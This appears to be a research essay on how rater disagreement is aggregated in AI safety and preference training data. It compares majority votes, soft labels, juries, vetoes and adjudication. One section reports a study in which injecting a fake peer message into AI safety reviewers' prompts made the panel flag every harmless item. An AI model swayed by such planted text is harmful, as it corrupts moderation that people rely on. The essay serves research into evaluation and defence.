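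For 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two replies each had the support of two or more participants. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If a developer had asked them to choose between these replies, one reply would have been marked as rejected in the training data.

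The 79% figure shows that participants found most replies acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they saw the prompts from different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported replies. The written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

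The study shows how much a forced choice can exaggerate small differences. Reply A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But a majority accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, so the three were nearly equal in acceptance. Forty-four prompts had no unique winner, and arbitrary tie-breaking may explain part of A's lead.

The study had only 20 participants, and Chua and colleagues assigned prompts to them at random. A prompt about one region or community may therefore have gone to three people from elsewhere, who could have missed what a local person would notice.

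### "Unsafe" verdicts that the majority overrode

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out the rules behind raters' safety judgments. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged whether a chatbot responded safely in each of 350 conversations. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers listed concepts that might appear in a conversation, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". A language model marked which concepts were present in each one.
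2. For each rater or demographic group, a program looked for combinations of concepts that predicted an "unsafe" verdict. It treated a conversation as safe if no combination matched.
3. The researchers compared each group's rules with those learned from the majority vote of all raters.

They first checked the method on artificial raters whose rules they knew. One language model labeled the same data under two sets of instructions, one that treated weapons as safe and one that treated drugs as safe. The method recovered this difference from the labels.

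For most demographic groups in DICES, rules picked out conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority label would not learn that these groups saw a problem. The rules explained fewer of the disagreements for women, white raters, graduates and Generation Z, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had the most influence on the majority.

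Some of these disagreements were between raters of different education levels or ages. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education judged this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe. In another, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials judged this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

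With only 350 conversations and many possible combinations of concepts, some rules may fit by chance. Each group's verdict is a majority vote, which hides dissent within the group. The rules can only label a conversation unsafe, so the method can't find groups that accept something the majority condemns. Muhumuza and colleagues mention reclaimed slurs, which a community may use harmlessly among its own members but outsiders may label as hateful.

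### Splits over length and layout

Many disagreements about chatbots concern more ordinary matters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets of human preferences. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which they had at most slight preferences.

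The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories. A single disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
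| Refusals for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Errors in this table are mistakes in the replies, which some raters may miss or take less seriously than others. They play a part in at most a quarter of disagreements, so most have other causes. But a rater outvoted on a reply's length loses less than one whose warning about harm the majority ignored. If a developer averages raters' length preferences and produces a medium-length reply, few people will be badly off.

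The amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends on its prompts. Disagreements about refusals were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but rare in HelpSteer2.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers read the replies. When three of them independently classified the causes of 50 more disagreements from each dataset, their agreement was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

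### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some raters may have no settled view for a majority to override. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same thing differently at different times. They found examples in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. One participant gave the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

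The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical prompt and reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected the cases because the scores differed, so the counts are some evidence of what causes inconsistency but not of how common it is.

A second dataset gives a better idea of how often raters score the same request differently. For *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls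 and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers then asked whether removing inconsistent raters would change the majority's verdicts. They grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. Less variation within themes counted as greater consistency. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

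For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flips when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure may combine both counts, in which case filtering out inconsistent raters flipped only about 11%.

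Either figure is large enough to matter, but the filter may not remove the right raters. It measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, unlike the test with reworded prompts. A rater who gives 5 to a question about storing a gun safely and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions will therefore look inconsistent on weapons, while one who gives both 80 will look consistent. The flips show that the verdict depends on who votes, but not that the excluded raters lacked genuine views.

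Developers can't easily predict which raters will be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency.

### Telling error, ambiguity and values apart

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement, which call for different responses. If raters misunderstand the task or carry it out wrongly, they need better training. If the instructions are unclear, the developer should rewrite them. If raters have different values, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each view.

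DICES contains examples of the first two. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had said, although their task was to judge the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The safety experts who supplied the reference answers considered such responses safe, but the instructions didn't settle the matter.

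A developer can separate these causes with a few follow-up checks:

1. Show raters the same item again after they have judged many others. A changed answer suggests a slip or the lack of a settled view.
2. Ask what they were judging and what led them to their answer. This can reveal that someone rated the wrong part of the conversation.
3. Clarify the instructions and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, the wording probably caused it.
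4. Check whether any remaining disagreement follows the same people or groups across similar items. If it does, a difference in values or knowledge is more likely.

Suppose three out of ten raters judged a chatbot's advice on fasting harmful. One might change their answer on a second viewing, and another might have rated the user's question instead of the advice. The third might give the same answer every time and explain how such advice affects people with eating disorders. A soft label of 0.3 counts these three judgments equally, but only the third is clearly a minority judgment worth protecting.

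Having raters repeat their judgments can't reveal every misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check, but is answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "supportive".

The meaning of a split also depends on the raters' role, as Coyne's distinctions suggest. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) separates crowd raters, who give their own views, from trained raters, who apply detailed guidelines. When trained raters disagree, the first things to check are the guidelines and how the raters applied them.

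Disagreement caused by ambiguous instructions can't always be separated from disagreement about values. To clarify whether it is safe for a chatbot to change the subject after a harmful remark, a developer has to decide how a chatbot ought to treat such remarks, which is a question of values. If the developer defines changing the subject as safe in the new instructions, raters may comply, and the disagreement will disappear from the data even though nobody has changed their mind.

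### Why three raters are too few

Most researchers use one to five raters per item, according to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*. Three are not enough to tell error from genuine disagreement, because either can produce a 2–1 vote. Suppose everyone thinks a reply is harmless, but each rater has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button. Three raters will split 27% of the time. If instead nobody makes mistakes and 30% of people think the reply is harmful, three raters will split 63% of the time.

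With 20 raters, five or more will call the reply harmful 4% of the time in the first case and 76% of the time in the second.

Small panels also leave some groups out altogether. If a group makes up 5% of the people a developer recruits from, 86% of randomly chosen panels of three will have no members from that group, as will 36% of panels of 20. A developer who wants a particular small group represented therefore needs to recruit its members deliberately.

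On a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off, and The Decoder reports that the best balance depends on the purpose. If a developer only wants to compare a model's answers with the majority's, many items with few raters each work well. Fewer items with many more raters each work better for capturing the range of opinion. Around 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well.

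The best number of raters per item rises further when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits carrying over from item to item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), this adjustment raised the number from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a dataset on toxic language. These numbers are best for particular statistical tests, so a smaller panel can still be useful. They do suggest that a panel of three, though suited to finding a majority, is too small to describe a minority well.

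Even with a large panel, the labels alone do not show why raters disagree. If 30 out of 100 raters misread an instruction in the same way, the split will look as stable as one caused by a difference in values.

### What datasets keep

Outsiders can investigate these causes only if a dataset's publisher releases enough detail, and publishers vary widely in how much they release.

| Dataset | Judgments released | Other information |
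|---|---|---|
| DICES | 123 individual ratings per conversation | Raters' demographic details and the kinds of harm they saw |
| PluriHarms | Individual scores from 0 to 100 | Raters' demographic and psychological traits |
| HateXplain | Three individual labels per post | Words each rater highlighted, but no backgrounds |
| MultiPref | Merged labels at first, individual ones later | How strongly each rater preferred a reply |
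| HelpSteer2 | Average scores at first, individual ones later | Each rater's score for each reply |
| BeaverTails, WildGuardMix | A single safe or unsafe label for each reply | Nothing about individual raters |

The first release of HelpSteer2 left out disagreement among raters in two ways. Its publisher had removed the pairs on which raters disagreed most, and gave only average scores for the rest. Zhang and colleagues later restored both the individual scores and the missing pairs, which was possible because the dataset's creators had kept the original records.

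Such releases are still uncommon for preference data. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) calls for more of them and cites an analysis which found that, after 2022, the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their raters were and how they trained them. Xu and colleagues suggest following courts that issue one binding decision and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

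Raters' reasons are recorded less often than any other part of their judgments. The Malaysian participants explained every rating, but that is slow and expensive at scale. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset on the safety of AI-generated images, required a written explanation only when a rater chose "other" on the form. That saves time, but a rater who disagreed with everyone else and chose a listed option left no explanation.

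Oesterling and colleagues avoid asking raters for reasons partly because people are often wrong about why they made a decision. The rules the researchers infer may predict a rater's verdicts better than the rater's own account would. But inferred rules are a poor substitute for stated reasons when holding raters accountable, because nobody can fairly ask a rater to defend a rule they never stated and may not agree with.

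Raters also have more reason than central bankers to stay anonymous, since they are private individuals with little power over the finished model. A developer can publish a permanent code for each rater instead of a name. Outsiders can then see whether the same person is always outvoted, and the developer can ask that person questions. Publishing detailed backgrounds still carries some risk of identifying raters. In the Malaysian study, some demographic categories had only one participant, whom an acquaintance might recognise.

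### Checks that remove dissenters

Developers have good reason not to trust every rater. Raters paid by the item can earn more by clicking quickly without reading, and dishonest ones might use a script or several accounts. In PRISM, one participant gave 91 out of 100 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. Such bad work can look like dissent. If a fifth of raters choose at random between "harmful" and "harmless", about 10% of raters will call a reply harmful even when everyone who read it thinks it is fine.

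The usual checks measure how often raters agree with each other or with reference answers. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues that using these checks also removes people with unusual views. Removing divergent raters or labels is an easy way to raise agreement scores, but the paper's claim that high scores require it is too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement.

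Suppose raters A and B agree with each other on 95% of items, and each agrees with C on 75%. If the developer removes C, average agreement between pairs of raters rises from 82% to 95%, whether C was careless or was the only one who recognised a coded insult.

Reference answers, often called gold labels, have a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests raters on 20 conversations and requires them to get 80% right. In five of the conversations, the chatbot changes the subject after a harmful remark, and the gold label is "safe". A rater who considers this unsafe but gets the other 15 right scores 75% and fails. The test is very good at catching careless raters, since someone guessing at random would pass less than 1% of the time. But it also excludes the rater who disagreed about changing the subject, and the developer loses their judgments on every other subject.

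Raters who expect their labels to be checked may hide their views. Munir and colleagues describe workers who suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. Better records can't recover these dissenting judgments, because they never enter the data.

Some developers of safety tests question whether high agreement should be the goal. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), they described how hard it was to get raters to agree, even after several meetings and rounds of labelling. Some regarded low agreement as a feature of the task, since people disagree about safety. But one pointed out that raters also disagree when labelling well-known image collections, where the right answer is easy to check. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that raters have different values.

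Better checks would test attention without testing opinion. A developer can limit gold labels to questions with undisputed answers, such as whether a reply only repeats the prompt. Developers can also repeat items, because a dissenter with a stable view will give the same answer again and someone clicking at random usually won't. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which makes the method less suitable for people who rate only a few items.

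These checks will still wrongly exclude some raters. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the excluded raters' answers in a separate file, with the reason for each exclusion. Anyone with access could then restore those answers and see which majority labels change.

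## Rules that keep rater disagreement, compared on one panel

Suppose twelve raters judge the same chatbot reply. Nine call it safe, and three, all from one community, call it harmful. The developer has already ruled out wrong clicks and misread instructions, so the split is a real difference of judgment. The aggregation rule determines what happens to the three votes.

A mean label records the reply as 0.25 harmful, and a majority label records it as safe. A ten-of-twelve rule and a unanimity rule both give no verdict, because neither answer has enough votes. If three votes for harm are enough to flag a reply, this one is labeled harmful. The developer could also decide how many of a jury's seats go to members of the community, or accept the majority's verdict and attach the three dissents, each with a reason and a name or permanent code.

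The table compares these rules on the four questions from the opening section. It assumes that the developer keeps only what each rule produces. For the chosen jury, it also assumes that everyone in the community would vote as the three did and everyone outside it would vote as the nine did.

| Rule | Result | Votes traceable to a person? | Reasons? | Can the three block or change the result? | Can anyone recover the split? |
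|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean label | 0.25 harmful | No | No | Each vote shifts it by 0.08 | Yes, as a share |
| Majority | Safe | No | No | No | No |
| Ten of twelve, or unanimity | No verdict | No | No | They block it | Only that there was one |
| Three-vote veto for harm | Harmful | No | No | They decide it | No |
| Chosen jury of twelve | Safe with up to five seats for the community, harmful with seven or more | Only predicted votes | No | If they get enough seats | Yes, as predicted votes |
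| Majority with signed dissent | Safe, with three dissents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three raters have the most power over the result under the veto and the least under signed dissent. Signed dissent records the disagreement, while the veto leaves no record that the other nine raters disagreed with the three.

### Training on the size of the split

Averaging can produce a score that no rater gave, such as rating the reply a quarter harmful when none of the twelve raters thought so. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal advice, avoids this by taking the median of three AI judges' scores for each answer. If two judges award a point and the third does not, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67. The project also keeps each judge's scores separately for studying disagreement.

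A share is more useful as a training target, because it tells the model how strongly to favour one reply over another. Cho, Park and Lee (2026), in *VPO*, train on the number of votes each side received. Suppose the twelve raters had compared the reply with a more cautious version, and nine preferred the original. The raw share is 0.75, but twelve people are a small sample, so Cho and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that has the smallest expected squared error. If every true share is equally likely beforehand, the estimate for $v_1$ votes against $v_2$ is

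$$\hat\theta = \frac{v_1+1}{v_1+v_2+2}$$

Adding one vote to each side turns a nine-to-three split into 10/14, or 0.71. A single vote gives 0.67 and a unanimous panel of twelve gives 0.93. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these correspond to score gaps of 0.92, 0.69 and 2.56. The gap is therefore finite even for a unanimous panel, whereas training on a hard label keeps widening it.

The method works with several kinds of preference training. *VPO* (2024), an earlier version, describes a variant in which the target gap grows in proportion to the strength of the preference, up to a fixed maximum. A vote of nine to three would set the target gap at 43% of that maximum. Cho and colleagues report that both their variants outperformed the methods they were based on. The three dissenters weaken the push towards the original reply, but the training data doesn't record that they came from one community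 or why they objected.

Other methods use soft targets but reduce the minority's share first. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) converts each rater's answer into a number with a margin of uncertainty and looks for a consensus among them. At this stage, it gives zero weight to raters far from the consensus, and what counts as far depends on how spread out the answers are. If nine of the twelve raters give exactly the same answer, the spread is zero and the other three drop out of the consensus.

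A second step brings the three back. It ranks all twelve raters by how close they are to the consensus and weights them by rank. The three raters' share of the weight depends on the midpoint and steepness of the weighting curve. With a midpoint of 0.5 and a steepness of 10, for example, they would have about 7% instead of 25%. This protects the result from careless raters, but the formula doesn't distinguish a careless rater from a member of a small community.

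Pan and colleagues report that their method preserves minority preferences better than competing methods. Their test for contested pairs of replies rewards a model for predicting a probability close to 50%. A model that predicted 50% for a pair that raters split three to one would get a perfect score, so the test is a better measure of caution than of whether the model learned the minority's share.

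### Five ways of handling the same ratings

The most direct comparison of these rules is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, which Ali, Zhao and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see offensive ones.

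Raters used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three raters scored each of the 1,761 replies, and their answers differed in 85.3% of cases. The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used each to train seven small and medium-sized models by direct preference optimization. They then compared the trained models with the originals.

| Training set | How the researchers built it | Average change in toxicity |
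|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rating counts separately | −0.242 |
| Average | Mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority | Most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater | A single rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1. Keeping all ratings reduced the score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the other method, a difference of 0.084. Ali and colleagues report this as a 53% advantage because the first reduction was 53% larger than the second, not because the replies were 53% less toxic.

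Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses it. Their results support using every rating but are weaker evidence for preserving disagreement. Averaging merges the ratings into one number, as majority voting does, yet it performed about as well as keeping them separate. It produced a 45% larger reduction than majority voting.

The small number of raters may explain much of the majority's poor result. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, and two raters who disagree always tie. The researchers broke ties by picking an answer at random, so the "majority" was often one rater's opinion, which fits the similar results for those two training sets. With twelve raters per reply, a majority label would depend on chance less often and might do better.

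The sets also differed in size. Keeping all ratings gave 5,475 judgments of toxicity, while averaging or majority voting gave one for each of the 1,761 replies. Full consensus probably left only about 250 replies, so its weak result may be due as much to a shortage of data as to the loss of dissent. Anyone who trains only on unanimous items faces the same shortage, though a bigger budget could make up for it.

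According to the supplement to the extended version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scoring 85% of the time on average. That is a small check, given that every comparison depends on this scoring. All seven models were also versions without safety restrictions, so their toxicity could fall further than a typical commercial chatbot's.

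The same supplement reports how training affected general knowledge, and no rule was best for every model. One model's accuracy on a standard test rose by 2.5 percentage points after training on all ratings but fell by 3.6 after training on majority labels. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 0.8 points with majority labels and fell by 0.5 with all ratings.

A low toxicity score also can't show whose judgment the model reflects. Ali and colleagues found that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035, less than half the difference between keeping all ratings and taking a majority. To find out whether a minority benefited, the researchers would have needed to show its members the trained models' replies.

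### Choosing who sits on the jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed that developers should decide openly whose judgments a model follows. They worked with 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. Their method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment. It uses the comment's text, the rater's earlier scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
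2. The person in charge fills twelve seats by naming characteristics, such as four women and two conservatives.
3. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description and predicts every juror's score.
4. It averages the scores within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. A comment counts as toxic if the result is 1 or more.

The person in charge can change the jury's makeup to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women. The program also shows how individual jurors would vote and searches for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision. Suppose it predicts an average score of 2.2 from members of the three dissenters' community and 0.5 from everyone else. A jury with three seats for the community would average 0.93, and one with four would average 1.07, so giving the community one more seat changes whether the reply counts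 as toxic.

The community needs only four seats here, compared with seven in the table, because averaged scores reflect how strongly people object. Three jurors who each gave the maximum score of 4 could outweigh nine who gave 0, since the average would be exactly 1. A developer who uses scores has therefore partly adopted a minority veto, perhaps unintentionally.

Gordon and colleagues compared the predictions with raters' actual ratings. The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only raters' group memberships was off by 0.81, so individual habits mattered a good deal. This is evidence against treating a community as having one opinion, as the table does for simplicity.

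They then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the sixteen juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters. Replacing the ordinary classifier with these juries reversed an average of 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. The study shows that the choice of jurors affects the decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

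A predicted vote is also a poor basis for accountability. The program predicts real raters' opinions of comments they never saw, and nobody can ask the raters to explain those opinions. Responsibility therefore rests with whoever chose the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use the method to avoid blame for its decisions, and that someone could deliberately choose biased jurors. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the people affected challenge it.

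Later work drops the shared jury. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should adapt to each user, because an average preference may suit nobody, and cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on one benchmark. For a disagreement about length or tone, personalisation seems better than any vote, since the nine and the three can each have the reply they like.

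But Gârbacea also wants universal safety limits that personalisation cannot override. Someone has to set those limits, and the twelve raters disagree about where they should be. If the reply spreads a slur, showing it only to people who consider it harmless doesn't protect the community it insults.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can also change what training tries to achieve. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced a method called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, trains a separate reward model for each group, and then adjusts the language model to make the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the objective is

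$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g]$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model and $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$. Suppose the nine raters value the original reply at 1 and a more cautious version at 0.6, while the three value them at 0 and 0.7. The original has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.625. But it leaves the three with nothing, whereas the cautious version gives both groups at least 0.6, so this objective favours it.

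Chakraborty and colleagues report that the method improved results for minority groups by more than 33% in their experiments without making results worse for the majority. This is possible when some replies suit both groups, as they may when one group wants concise answers and the other wants friendly ones, but not when every improvement for one group makes results worse for the other.

Group size doesn't affect this objective. Three raters out of 1,200 would have the same influence as three out of twelve, provided the program recognised them as a group. A group that disliked almost everything would control the result, because its reward would always be the lowest. The method also assumes that 0.6 means the same for both groups, which ordinary comparisons between replies can't establish.

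### Vetoes in panels of AI judges

AI judges often approve work they should reject, which is a reason to consider a veto. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote feedback. Most judges recognised over 96% of valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

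The study used each voting rule to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error was 4.8 percentage points under simple majority voting and 2.8 points when four "invalid" votes were enough to reject a comment. This four-vote veto rejected 30.9% of invalid comments, up from 19.2%, and accepted 95.5% of valid ones.

These figures are much better for rating a model than for judging a particular comment. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so out of 1,000 comments the veto would catch about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. The 65 rejections would be close to the true total of 75, but nearly two-thirds of them would be mistakes. Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold. With such labels they could estimate each judge's bias directly, which cut the largest error to 1.2 points.

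*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found a similar trade-off when AI judges compared claims with evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence conflicted, but a panel of three, deciding by majority vote, gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. One of these claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%. Having judges break the question into parts reduced such errors, but partly because they then labelled some one-sided evidence as conflicting.

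A unanimity rule for approval gives every judge a veto. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed every possible committee from six models and had each committee check 492 AI-written database queries. A committee approved a query only if all its members did. Small committees of strong models approved fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, though much depended on which models they contained. Adding a judge can never increase approvals, so each new member lowers the chance of approving any query, good or bad.

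Ullah and Serwadda chose this rule because a wrong query can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, while a rejected one goes to a person for review. Without that review, the rule would discard good queries whenever one judge was too strict.

Two rules that agree when every vote is counted can disagree when one is missing, because their defaults differ. Suppose one of the three dissenting answers in the panel of twelve is lost. A rule that flags a reply on three votes for harm now passes it, with only two such votes, while a rule that passes a reply only on ten votes for safety still rejects it, with nine. Jain and colleagues had this problem because 9.7% of their judges' answers were missing or unusable. Majority voting treated comments without enough "valid" votes as invalid, and its largest error was 14.8 points until they repaired the data, whereas the four-vote veto hardly changed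 with the repair.

The number of votes needed for a veto also determines how much harm a careless rater can do. Suppose a reply is harmless and each of twelve raters has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging it. If one vote were enough, the panel would flag the reply 46% of the time. Requiring three votes would reduce that to 2%. If one of the twelve were hostile and flagged everything, the 2% would rise to 10%, because a veto would then take only two mistakes from the other raters.

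A three-vote veto can also fail to protect the people it is meant for. If a community makes up 10% of the raters and all its members would object, a randomly chosen panel of twelve will include at least three of them only 11% of the time. The veto helps such a group only if the developer deliberately recruits its members or lowers the threshold for them.

### Discussing the case before deciding

The twelve raters could also use adjudication after discussion. Each rater first answers alone, then those who disagree explain their reasoning, and either the group agrees on an answer or a more senior person chooses one.

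Discussing cases until raters agree works well when one person has noticed something that others can check. In a study published in 2018, Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google had three retina specialists grade photographs of eyes for damage from diabetes, first separately and then in discussion until they agreed. When the agreed grade differed from the original majority's, the most common reason was that the majority had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that a specialist who had seen it could point out to the others.

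Quanze Chen and colleagues (2019) paired crowdworkers who disagreed about what a sentence stated and let them argue in a live chat. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points.

These tasks had answers that a good argument could establish. Gordon and colleagues doubt that discussion can settle most disagreements about what counts as harassment. The three dissenters might persuade the nine by explaining an insult that the others hadn't recognised. The dissenters might also give in because they were outnumbered, so the developer should keep the first votes and ask anyone who switches why.

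*Voting or Consensus?* (Lars Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for how a group of AI agents reaches a decision after discussing a problem. Voting rules improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while rules that required a set level of agreement improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. Adding agents improved results, but adding rounds of discussion before a vote made them worse.

One plausible explanation is that trying different approaches helps agents solve reasoning problems, and long discussion discourages this. Repeated checking may help more with questions of fact. The experiment measured correct answers, so it doesn't show which rule would treat the three dissenters better.

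Sharing opinions can also lead a whole panel to the wrong answer. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) describes a test in which six AI reviewers decided by majority whether content was harmful. The researchers inserted a message from supposed peers, giving the wrong answer, into every reviewer's prompt. The panel then flagged every harmless item as harmful. It missed few additional harmful items, because pressure to pass content affected reviewers much less than pressure to flag it.

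The "peers" were only text in the prompt, so this was not a real discussion. But the result suggests that passing opinions between judges could worsen the correlated errors that Kohli measured.

### Giving split items to someone who decides

A rule that ends in no verdict is useful only if someone then reviews the case. Close votes deserve that review because they are often wrong. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), when a panel of AI judges was divided enough for one vote to matter, its judges wrongly rejected correct code 33.7% of the time, compared with 7.5% on other items. They also accepted faulty code more often (53.6% compared with 39.1%). A tie-breaking rule can add to either kind of error, so choosing one is part of choosing a default verdict.

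Sending only split items for review misses false claims that every judge accepts, as *JuryProbe* (2026) points out. *JuryProbe* tests a panel on claims with known answers and compares how often all its members are wrong together with what their individual error rates would predict. If this happens too often, the developer has the panel's cases checked against trusted sources. For human raters, a developer could similarly review a random sample of unanimous items.

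Reviewing every disagreement would be expensive. In the AAAI study, raters differed on 85.3% of replies, although many of these differences may have been only one point. A developer needs a narrower rule for choosing which replies to review, such as three votes for harm, or two from people in the group that the reply concerns. In the example, the three votes would send the reply to a reviewer without deciding its label, so one careless or hostile rater could waste the reviewer's time but could not decide the label.

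The reviewer needs reasons as well as the share of votes, so raters have to write a sentence or two when they vote, before they know whether they will be in the minority. The nine in the majority should also give reasons, because the reviewer may want to know whether they considered the dissenters' objection and rejected it or never thought of it. The Bank of England also asks both its majority and its minority for reasons.

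If the reviewer sides with the nine, the reply keeps the label "safe". The record would contain the three dissents under the raters' permanent codes, along with the reviewer's name and answer to their objection. If users later complain about the reply, the developer can find other replies to which the same raters objected for the same reason. The record doesn't change what the model learns in the meantime. A developer who also wants the three dissents to affect training can keep the signed record and train on the share of votes, because both methods use the same individual answers.
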